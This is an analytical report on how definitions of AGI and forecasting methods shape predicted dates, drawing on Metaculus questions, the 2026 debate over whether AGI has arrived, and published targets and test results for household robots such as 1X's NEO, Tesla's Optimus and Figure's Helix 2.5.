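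Definitions of AGI set different human standards, from an ordinary adult to a Nobel Prize winner. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in ability, education and tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. A definition can avoid most of this problem by naming a percentile and a list of occupations, but those choices are arbitrary.

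Most definitions leave out cost, and those that mention efficiency can be unclear about how to measure it. The nonprofit ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tests this with puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Measured by moves, Astra is the more efficient learner. But its highest-scoring run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per game. The electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

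Five of the seven definitions in the table don't require physical work, so an AI that can't pick up a cup could still meet any of those five.

The choice of judge also affects the date, since a ruling can come well after the event, as LEAP's probably would. The Microsoft contract defines AGI by money, which avoids the argument about intelligence. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned $8 billion in cash, so AGI in the contract's sense could come years after a system that met every other definition. It could also come without such a system, if OpenAI sold enough of something less general. Some forecasts give no definition, such as the "AGI 2027" prediction that Lee (2026) criticises in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

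### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus users forecast two versions of AGI, each with four parts. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the original wording of the weaker version, which Metaculus now calls "weakly general AI". *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* covers the stricter version.

| | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
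| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | 90% on average across the subjects in MMLU |
| Problem-solving | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, counting only the first answer |
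| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, with a suitable robot body and written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. Winograd schemas are sentences in which you need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. MMLU is a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

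A single system has to do all four tasks and be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress, so four separate programs packaged together would not count. The weaker question requires tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, while the stricter one requires tasks that at least some people can do. Either question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a decision by a committee made up of the question's author and two experts the author picks. The official date is the day the system's abilities became public, even if the ruling comes much later.

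The questions' details have changed over time. The forecasting site Manifold has a copy of the stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with older wording that also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. The weaker question originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which would be very hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

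On the weaker question, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, counts three of the four parts as met, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Those are three different systems, although a newer model can presumably do what its predecessors did. The Turing test part is also less settled than his count suggests. Judges in a March 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did real people, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, but there is no ruling from the Loebner Prize itself. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Astra's skill at learning unfamiliar games suggests that Montezuma's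 Revenge is no great obstacle, but ARC Prize's games are turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time.

On the stricter question, the robot is probably the main obstacle. In *Forecasting AGI* (February 2025), Ånestrand found that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the threshold, and GPT-4 scored 22% on APPS, far below it. He thought robotics and APPS were furthest from completion, and noted that most of the best models had no published score on either MMLU or APPS. AI has improved so much at programming since then that the best current models could probably reach both thresholds. It is harder to judge whether they could pass the two-hour Turing test, which is much tougher than the one GPT-4.5 passed. A very capable AI could fail it by answering too fast or knowing too much.

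80,000 Hours considers the stricter definition both too strict and too loose. The definition includes a robotics requirement, so an AI that could do any remote job might not qualify. But none of its four parts tests long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both questions also accept a demonstration, whereas LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale.

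### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They define it as competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth in each. They then look for evidence at three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They find that the best models reach the first two levels, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it.

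They argue largely by removing requirements. No person knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so perfection can't be necessary. A body can't be necessary either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and nobody doubted his intelligence. They also dismiss profit and speed, which they regard as possible products of intelligence rather than part of it.

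*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the most detailed reply. It says that AGI has historically meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that the *Nature* commentary replaces this with good performance on tests. Developers can train a model for a test, and a model can reach the right answer in the wrong way. In one experiment the paper cites, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people became less sure of their judgments while the models stayed confident.

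This reply's early-2026 claim that models were brittle outside familiar tests is now dated. By September, Astra was beating the median person at games it had to figure out from scratch. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Astra's score also depended on the setup, rising from 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard one to 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

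Other critics attack the argument's premises. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Tech Policy Press published a reply that rejects functionalism, the theory that whatever consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent. Rejecting functionalism may be a good objection in philosophy, but it has little bearing on dates, because someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do an accountant's job only needs to know how it will behave.

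Executives have been less careful with definitions. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, when AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, adding that Fridman had not said the company had to last. Kahn notes that in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September Huang declared that AGI had arrived with Astra, which was trained on Nvidia's chips, this time without giving any definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and Fortune (2026) reported that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

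OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". His remarks wouldn't resolve either Metaculus question, since a developer would have to say that the system meets the four written criteria.

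Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accepts that AGI is here in a barely competent form and accuses the sceptics of changing their criteria. It points out that Marcus helped develop the Hendrycks definition but now prefers ten requirements of his own, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the Hendrycks definition.

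Neither side in this dispute needs to predict anything, so different expectations about progress can't be the cause. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier dispute over a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. People largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. In the current dispute, the two sides also disagree about how reliable the models are, but most of the dispute would disappear if everyone adopted one definition.

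*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument that, because brains are physical systems, a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Anyone who accepts its thesis disagrees with Hassabis about what machines can do, even if they both define AGI the same way.

### The same forecasters, different definitions

The two Metaculus questions each have between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, presumably many of the same people, so comparing the questions comes close to comparing answers from a single group. The two older rows below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the June figures come from Metaculus.

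| Forecast made | Weaker question, median | Stricter question, median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | about 15 years |
| About mid-2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | almost 6 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | almost 5 years |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | about 3 years |

The forecasts vary more by when they were made than by which definition they use. Between 2022 and 2026, the median for the stricter question moved more than 26 years earlier, though the wording barely changed. The median was still February 2033 in early September 2026, so more than two years of that shift happened in under two months. Comparing an October forecast with one from the spring can therefore introduce nearly as large a difference as comparing the two definitions.

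The users' uncertainty is even larger. In late October, their 50% interval for the stricter question spanned eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weaker question, the interval started on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. But giving past dates some probability is also reasonable, because a committee could later decide that an existing system had met the criteria.

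Wording had a much bigger effect in the 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. Respondents gave a median of 2047 for when machines would outdo people at every task, and 2116 for when all occupations could be automated. The two dates are 69 years apart even though, as 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are made up of tasks. The respondents may have been thinking of jobs like the priesthood, in which people will want a human however good the machines are, and they may also not have thought about the question very carefully.

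Another answer from the survey supports the second explanation. The researchers gave a 25% chance that AI would outdo people at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Doing every task includes doing that job, so the second probability should be at least about as high as the first. The 69-year gap therefore reflects how people answer surveys more than how far apart the two events are. Subtracting it from another forecast to correct for definitions would be a mistake.

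### The same definition, different forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts, mostly by individual researchers and executives, up to April 2026. Its shared definition of AGI is AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart runs from 2026 to 2046, with Kokotajlo listed first and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, last.

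The forecasts in FutureSearch's chart don't all use quite the same definition of AGI. FutureSearch's author admits that the chart's definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people in it. For example, the chart includes Metaculus, whose stricter question requires a robot. But differences in definition can't easily explain the whole range of dates. The research group Epoch AI compares Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away, with Eli Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031, well over ten years earlier. Epoch AI says the crucial difference between the two is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI. In its survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted that year's AI progress about equally well.

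Erdil and Lifland could predict the same test scores for next year and still be more than a decade apart on AGI, because they disagree about what will happen in offices. A more precise definition of AGI would make that disagreement easier to see but wouldn't resolve it.

Metaculus's stricter definition offers another comparison, because other groups have used it. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The following year the forecasting group Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030. The wording was the same and the dates were 18 years apart, which looks like a huge disagreement between forecasters. But ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and in 2022 the median of Metaculus users was itself in the 2050s. The superforecasters may hardly have disagreed with other forecasters of their time. (Samotsvety's members also had a stronger interest in AI, so the difference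 in dates isn't the whole explanation either.)

Different groups can give quite similar dates when they use the same definition and forecast at the same time. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks of 2026, and their medians were three years apart.

### Why the spread does not divide neatly

Among Metaculus users in 2026, changing the definition of AGI shifted the predicted date by three to five years. Individual forecasters can differ by more than a decade, and the date a forecast was made can shift it by two years or more. These differences can't be added up and converted to percentages of the total spread, because the effect of a definition depends on who is using it.

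Suppose AI must gain 10 points on some scale of ability to meet an easy definition of AGI and 15 points to meet a hard one. An optimist expects 5 points a year and a pessimist half a point.

| | Easy definition | Hard definition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2 years | 3 years |
| Pessimist | 20 years | 30 years |

The forecasts range from 2 to 30 years, a spread of 28 years. Starting from the optimist's forecast for the easy definition of AGI, switching to the hard definition adds one year, and then switching to the pessimist adds 27. In the other order, switching forecasters adds 18 years and switching definitions adds 10. Definitions therefore account for 4% or 36% of the spread, depending on which is changed first, and neither figure is more correct.

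The Metaculus gap likewise shrank from about 15 years to three as users came to expect faster progress. Kokotajlo, who expects very fast progress, puts about a year between an Automated Coder and an AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The exact definition matters less to people with shorter timelines.

The gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus is the hardest to explain. Their medians in late spring 2026 were 2050 and February 2033, so the 17-year gap can't come from forecasting at different times. LEAP's definition sets a higher professional standard and adds a cost limit, while Metaculus's adds a robot requirement. Metaculus users also seem to be unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Putting both definitions to the same people at the same time would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who is forecasting. If LEAP's experts gave a date in the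 2030s for the Metaculus definition, wording would account for most of the gap. If they still answered about 2050, the two groups would really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

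## When will a capable home robot be available, and what counts as available?

In October 2025, 1X began taking deposits in the United States for NEO, a humanoid home robot. By early November 2026, no paying customer seems to have received one. A year earlier, the median forecast was August 2032 for a reliable robot that does many chores and July 2041 for a robot that can safely change a baby's diaper.

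The table below lists these and other published dates in order, each for a different event. Optimus is Tesla's humanoid robot, and Voxel is a planned home robot from Tuesday Labs, a New York startup.

| Event | Date | Kind of date | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO opens for orders | October 2025 | Already happened | |
| First NEO reaches a customer | By the end of 2026 | Company target | October 2025, repeated since |
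| Optimus reaches outside companies | About the end of 2027 | Company target | October 2026 |
| Voxel reaches US customers | 2028 or later | Company target | October 2026 |
| US consumers can get an Optimus | May 2029 | Median forecast | Autumn 2025 |
| An expensive robot can get around almost any US home | 2030 or later | Lower bound | January 2018 |
| A reliable, general household robot exists | August 2032 | Median forecast | November 2025 |
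| An affordable robot can get around almost any US home | 2035 or later | Lower bound | January 2018 |
| A robot on sale can change a diaper unaided | July 2041 | Median forecast | November 2025 |

The company targets are the earliest dates that have not yet passed, and none includes a standard for how well the robot has to work.

### NEO's orders and deliveries

Jang and colleagues announced that 1X would ship its first orders to homes in 2026. Buyers who paid $20,000 for early access would get priority delivery that year, while subscribers at $499 a month would wait until a later, unspecified date. The subscription has a six-month minimum, according to Merritt, so it costs at least about $3,000. Renting becomes more expensive than buying after 40 months.

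1X's factory in Hayward, California, started full production in April 2026, but its first robots went to the company's research lab and to what 1X calls internal home testing. In May, 1X aimed to reach its first private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise of deliveries in 2026. The hardware he describes in use is a defective, bodiless head that 1X staff had set up to control a television. A week later, SMARTmania reported that employees had been first in line for complete robots and that some American customers should get theirs by the end of the year.

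Headlines can make home robots sound more available than the articles report. In 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch"). The article describes a robot that people can order and a journalist's trial of it, but no delivery to a customer.

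1X could say it had shipped to customers in 2026 if it delivered just one robot by the end of the year. Its promise of priority delivery is harder to keep. 1X said it sold out its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. The factory can build 10,000 a year, so even at full capacity from May to December it would have made only about 6,700, and some of those went to staff. Many people with reservations will therefore have to wait until 2027, though 1X may not have promised some of them earlier delivery.

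"Sold out" is also a generous description, since a reservation costs only a refundable $200, or 1% of the price. Ten thousand deposits come to $2 million, compared with the $200 million that full purchases would bring in. Customers can easily change their minds after reading the first reviews.

The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* calls opening the factory "the easy part". No manufacturer has yet shown that a home robot can do enough different jobs well enough for people to keep paying for it.

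### Optimus and Voxel

Tesla is building robots that the public can't buy. On 21 October 2026 it told shareholders that production of its "first production-quality bots" had begun in Fremont, California, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla gave no price or count of robots built. Tesla will keep the first robots inside the company to collect training data.

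Speaking to investors that day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected the main technical problems to be solved around the end of 2027, at about the time of the first deliveries outside Tesla, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. Those first robots would probably go to industry for dangerous or repetitive work. He also wants to sell to households, but only "over time", according to a paraphrase in cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*.

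The end of 2027 is therefore a target for factories and warehouses, and Tesla has no dated target for homes. Techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* reports that in early 2026 Musk said Tesla would start selling Optimus to the public "next year", which would be 2027. Someone who compared only the dates would miss the change in customer and think Tesla was on schedule. Tesla started its production line before the end of 2026, as planned, but it probably missed Musk's earlier prediction of 5,000 robots in 2025.

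Independent forecasters doubted a 2027 consumer launch well before October. A companion question to Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) asks when they will be. In autumn 2025, its 161 forecasters gave a median date of 23 May 2029 and a 25% chance by 9 July 2027. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the chance of Tesla meeting Musk's target by the end of 2027 was about 31%. His latest remarks are a reason to lower that estimate. The same users put the chance that Tesla could mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 at 18%, which looks low now that a high-volume line is running.

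Tuesday Labs is much further from having a product. It takes $200 refundable deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot meant to tidy rooms, fetch things, water plants and tell owners where it last saw their keys. The projected price is $20,000 and US deliveries are due in "2028 or later", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a robotics newsletter. Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign, while NEO already has a working factory. Americans can reserve either robot on nearly the same terms, so an open order page is very weak evidence that a robot will arrive soon.

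### What would a reliable robot have to do?

The most detailed public test comes from a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Mantic's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* reproduces its rules. Before 1 January 2030, somebody has to develop a robot that can, without human control:

- get around a variety of homes, including doorways, different floor surfaces and more than one story, while avoiding furniture and pets and handling glassware safely;
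- do at least five complete chores from a list covering cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets;
- adjust to a household's routines and follow its instructions;
- recognize dangers such as electrical hazards and fire risks;
- match or beat most people's results, in no more than five times the time they would take;
- fail no more than 5% of the time.

Independent reviews or good case studies also have to show that it works in real homes and that its users are highly satisfied.

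Requiring a robot to "complete" a chore makes the test much harder. Laundry, for example, includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting clothes away, so a robot that only folds shirts would not get credit for it. The list has six categories. If "five chores" means five categories, a robot can skip only one, so it must do at least one of cooking and pet care. If it means any five individual jobs, the test is far easier. The market's author makes the final decision.

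The time limit is fairly lenient, since a job that takes a person 20 minutes could take the robot 100. A robot at the limit on failures would be useful but would still leave its owner with some work. A failure is any error that a person has to fix for the chore to reach a minimum standard. A household that assigns four chores a day would have one failure every five days on average, and only a 24% chance of a week without one.

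The rules don't require the robot to be on sale, so a prototype could pass if outsiders had tested it in enough homes. The market is therefore a forecast of when a robot will reach the dependable stage.

In July 2025 the Manifold market gave a 52% chance of this happening before 2030. Metaculus also has a question about a "reliable and general household robot", listed among the related questions on its *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). In November 2025 the 53 forecasters on the household robot question had a median of August 2032 and a 50% interval from April 2029 to June 2038. If the probability between April 2029 and August 2032 is spread evenly, their forecast gives about a 30% chance before 2030, far below the Manifold figure.

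It isn't clear why the two differ by 22 percentage points. The questions share a key phrase but could differ in their detailed terms, and a group of 53 people is small enough for a few newcomers to move the median. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, was closer to Metaculus. He expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until roughly 2035.

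All of these estimates are at least about a year old and predate the opening of NEO's factory. Forecasts about home robots can change a lot in a few months, so anyone quoting these should check the current values first.

### How much one condition matters

One Metaculus forecast did rise sharply. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Forecasters put the chance at 42% to 45% in autumn 2025 and at 74% in July 2026. The number of forecasters also grew from about 70 to 112, so part of the rise may be due to the change in who was forecasting.

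The forecasters' stated reasons include falling prices for Chinese humanoids and progress at research labs. Many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, so price is no longer much of an obstacle. The forecasters also said that uncertainty about the resolution criteria makes a "yes" more likely, which means some of the 74% reflects an expectation that the judges will be lenient. The main reason they gave for doubt is that robots still need a human operator to learn complex tasks.

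The headline question has no list of chores or maximum failure rate. A cheap robot that watched a video and then folded towels badly might count, though it would certainly fail the Manifold test. This probably explains why forecasters gave a 74% chance of a robot that met the looser standard before 2030, while the median forecast for a reliable one was 2032. However, the two forecasts were also made eight months apart.

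The Tesla question also has no reliability requirement, but it requires the robot to come from Tesla. The median forecast was May 2029. If any maker's robot counted, the date might well be 2026, since one delivered NEO could be enough.

The diaper question is about when the general public will be able to buy a robot that can change an infant's diaper "reliably and safely" without assistance. In November 2025 it had only 18 forecasters, and their median was July 2041. That is almost nine years after the median for the reliable household robot, even though this robot would need to do only one job. But the job involves a moving baby, and no parent would accept a 5% failure rate. A manufacturer might also hold back a robot that could do it, for fear of being sued after one accident.

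Other evidence suggests that caring for people is harder for robots than handling objects. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that it would be 2028 at the earliest before a robot could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his summer 2026 review of his old forecasts, he says he knows of no robot that has been shown to do even one of these tasks repeatedly, and he expects the real date to be "much, much further away".

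### Can a robot get around an ordinary house?

Brooks also set dates for a more basic robot that can move around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture, but doesn't have to do any chores. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

Eight and a half years later, he says nobody has managed the laboratory demonstration. Companies film their humanoids on movie sets made to look like homes, with wide clear walkways and no people. He therefore says his 2030 and 2035 dates are in danger. Both dates are lower bounds, so he seems to mean that readers should now expect the products well after those years.

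A company Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows more than most people about the obstacles robots meet on household floors. His current company makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories, which also gives him a commercial interest in another kind of machine. "Just about any US home" is a very demanding standard. A robot that could handle four out of five homes would fail to meet it but could still have millions of buyers.

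Brooks's dates conflict with the Manifold price more than with anything in the table at the start of the section. To pass the market's test, a robot has to get around many kinds of homes, on more than one floor. If no such product can exist before 2030, only a prototype could pass in time, and it would need independent reviews from real homes and satisfied users. That is possible, but someone who accepts his dates would probably put the chance below 52%. Here the forecasters really do disagree about how fast robots will improve.

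### Estimating a share of the work

Another way to forecast home robots is to estimate how much housework machines could take over. In 2020 and 2021, researchers asked a panel of experts what percentage of the time people spend on various household tasks could be automated in five and in ten years. The panel estimated that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated in ten years, that is, by 2030 or 2031.

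Asking experts what share of the time spent on dishes can be automated avoids the argument about what counts as a robot, but the answer is difficult to turn into a date. For a household that spends 30 minutes a day on dishes, an answer of 47% means about 14 minutes. Machines might save 14 minutes in every home, or all 30 in nearly half of homes and nothing in the rest. The machine might be just a better dishwasher, not a robot. Because the question was about what *can* be automated, a laboratory system could count. An expert could have answered 47% and still agreed with Brooks that no robot that works in almost any home will be on sale before 2030.

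The LEAP panel considered household robots through three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slowest, robots can make a cup of coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. They work more slowly than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. The panelists estimated how likely each scenario was to be the *best match* of the three. Someone who expected no such robots by 2030 would still have to favor the slow scenario, so its score isn't the probability that these robots will exist. These robots would also fail the Manifold test because they sometimes need human guidance.

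### Is NEO available?

The answer for NEO depends on the wording. The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Wording | Does NEO count? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Open for orders | Yes | Americans can reserve one for $200 |
| Delivered to a paying customer | Apparently not yet | Employees got the first robots |
| Delivered outside the United States | No | Other countries have to wait until at least 2027 |
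| Learns from video and costs less than $20,000 (Metaculus) | Probably not | The price is exactly $20,000 |
| Gets around almost any US home (Brooks) | Not shown | Brooks knows of no demonstration, even in a laboratory |
| Reliable and general (Manifold) | No | A person has to guide it through unfamiliar chores |
| Changes a diaper unaided | No | 1X doesn't offer this |

The Metaculus question in the fourth row requires a price under $20,000, and 1X charges exactly $20,000 for NEO. A one-dollar discount would meet that requirement without any change to the robot. 1X also has a good case that NEO meets the video requirement, because in January it introduced an AI model built on a huge number of internet videos. NEO uses the model to generate a short video of the task and then converts the video into movements, though five seconds of movement take twelve seconds to compute.

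NEO is much further from passing the Manifold test. 1X says that from the first day it will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights, but none of these is on the market's list of chores. Its new hands have touch sensors and can control their grip, but it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday housework (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). In the early press trial, a remote operator did every chore. 1X has also blocked all cooking at launch, so if the market requires five of the six categories, NEO would have to manage all the others, including pet care.

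The hardest case is a chore that NEO finishes with one of 1X's Experts steering it remotely. The owner gets a clean kitchen, but the chore would not count under the Manifold rules, which require the robot to work autonomously. Brooks faced a similar question about driverless taxis and decided to count Waymo's cars, although staff can send them commands remotely, but not cars with a safety driver in the front seat. An Expert who wears a headset and controls NEO's arms throughout a task is more like the safety driver, so NEO would probably fail under his rule too.

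Some buyers may also reject remote help because the Expert sees the home through the robot's cameras, though only during sessions the owner schedules and approves. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but the robot then won't enter those rooms by itself either, so it can't clean them. Someone who refuses remote sessions can still buy NEO, but will get only what it can do unaided.

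1X expects NEO to need Experts less and less as its software improves. If that happens, a robot already in a customer's home could go from failing the Manifold test to passing it. No launch would mark the change, so two careful reviewers could easily date it a year apart.

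## What can home robots do today without human help?

In September 2026 a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure made beds, folded towels and picked up toys in 30 homes it had never entered before. It finished the whole job in 56% of its attempts. Robots also did best at bedroom and laundry chores in a wider review that Epoch AI published in February. None of these robots was yet dependable, meaning that a family could leave it to work alone and count on the chores being finished.

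### Epoch AI's ratings

For the February review, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, looked at what robots could do without human control and gave each task one of five levels:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
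- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do it commercially and meet the field's standards of safety and quality.

Picking varied items in a warehouse reached the top level, with reliability above 99%. None of the six household tasks got past the third.

| Task | Level | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
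| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | T-shirts and shorts at 95% success, harder items such as jeans at 75% | Commercial use on a full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded and started a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
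| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Dropped a bag into an outdoor bin | Lifting the bag out of its indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Walked to a plant and poured | Aim, since water landed on leaves and on the floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, made a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad, and learning a new recipe from a few examples |

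The laundry figures come from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. DYNA Robotics, another company, has done much better on easier items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human intervention, and its machines later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. That is dependable work, but folding towels all day is much simpler than folding a family's mix of jeans, socks and inside-out T-shirts.

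Kitchens are harder because the job has several parts. Figure's robot managed the dishwasher, including the detergent, about 40% slower than a person, but only with larger items, not forks or knives. Physical Intelligence had the best results on counters and pans. Cooking also requires good timing, because burning food can't be reversed. Professional chefs use the most capable cooking machine in the review, and they peel and cut the ingredients first.

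Epoch rated whichever robot did each task best, humanoid or not, and many of the strongest results came from robotic arms without legs. The levels are therefore closer to an upper limit on what humanoids can do.

### Why unfamiliar homes matter more than speed

The household robots in the review took two to ten times as long as a person on most tasks, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider slowness the main obstacle. If an owner needs ten minutes to fold a load of washing and the robot takes 50 while the owner is out at work, the owner still saves ten minutes.

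Transfer is a robot's ability to use a skill in new places and on new objects. The review found good evidence of it only for laundry and tidying. A robot without it is much less useful, because its maker would have to collect data in every customer's home, and perhaps again after the customer bought something new, such as a duvet.

A robot's ability to handle unfamiliar conditions seems to depend on variety in its training data. In an April 2025 experiment, Physical Intelligence trained one version of its model without data from stationary robots in many other homes. The rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 86% to 66% under familiar conditions and from 94% to 33% under unfamiliar ones.

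Besides working in new homes, a robot must handle variation within the same task. A dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty, and food on a plate may be fresh or dried on. Epoch's reviewers found no tests of this kind of variation.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure rented its 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its robots. The company had trained the model on the three chores in other places and collected no data in the test homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the model. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the training data for the chores.

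Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict scoring with no partial credit. Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold every towel with its corners within about an inch of each other, or pull both pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the cover. It had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

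Figure also ran a comparison model with the same design and chore training as Helix 2.5. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's huge collection of data on human behavior. According to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a Russian newspaper commentary, people record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras. The counts below come from Figure's chart, as copied in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

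| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Pick up 13–15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All attempts | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives 9% for the comparison model, but the counts work out at 8.3%.)

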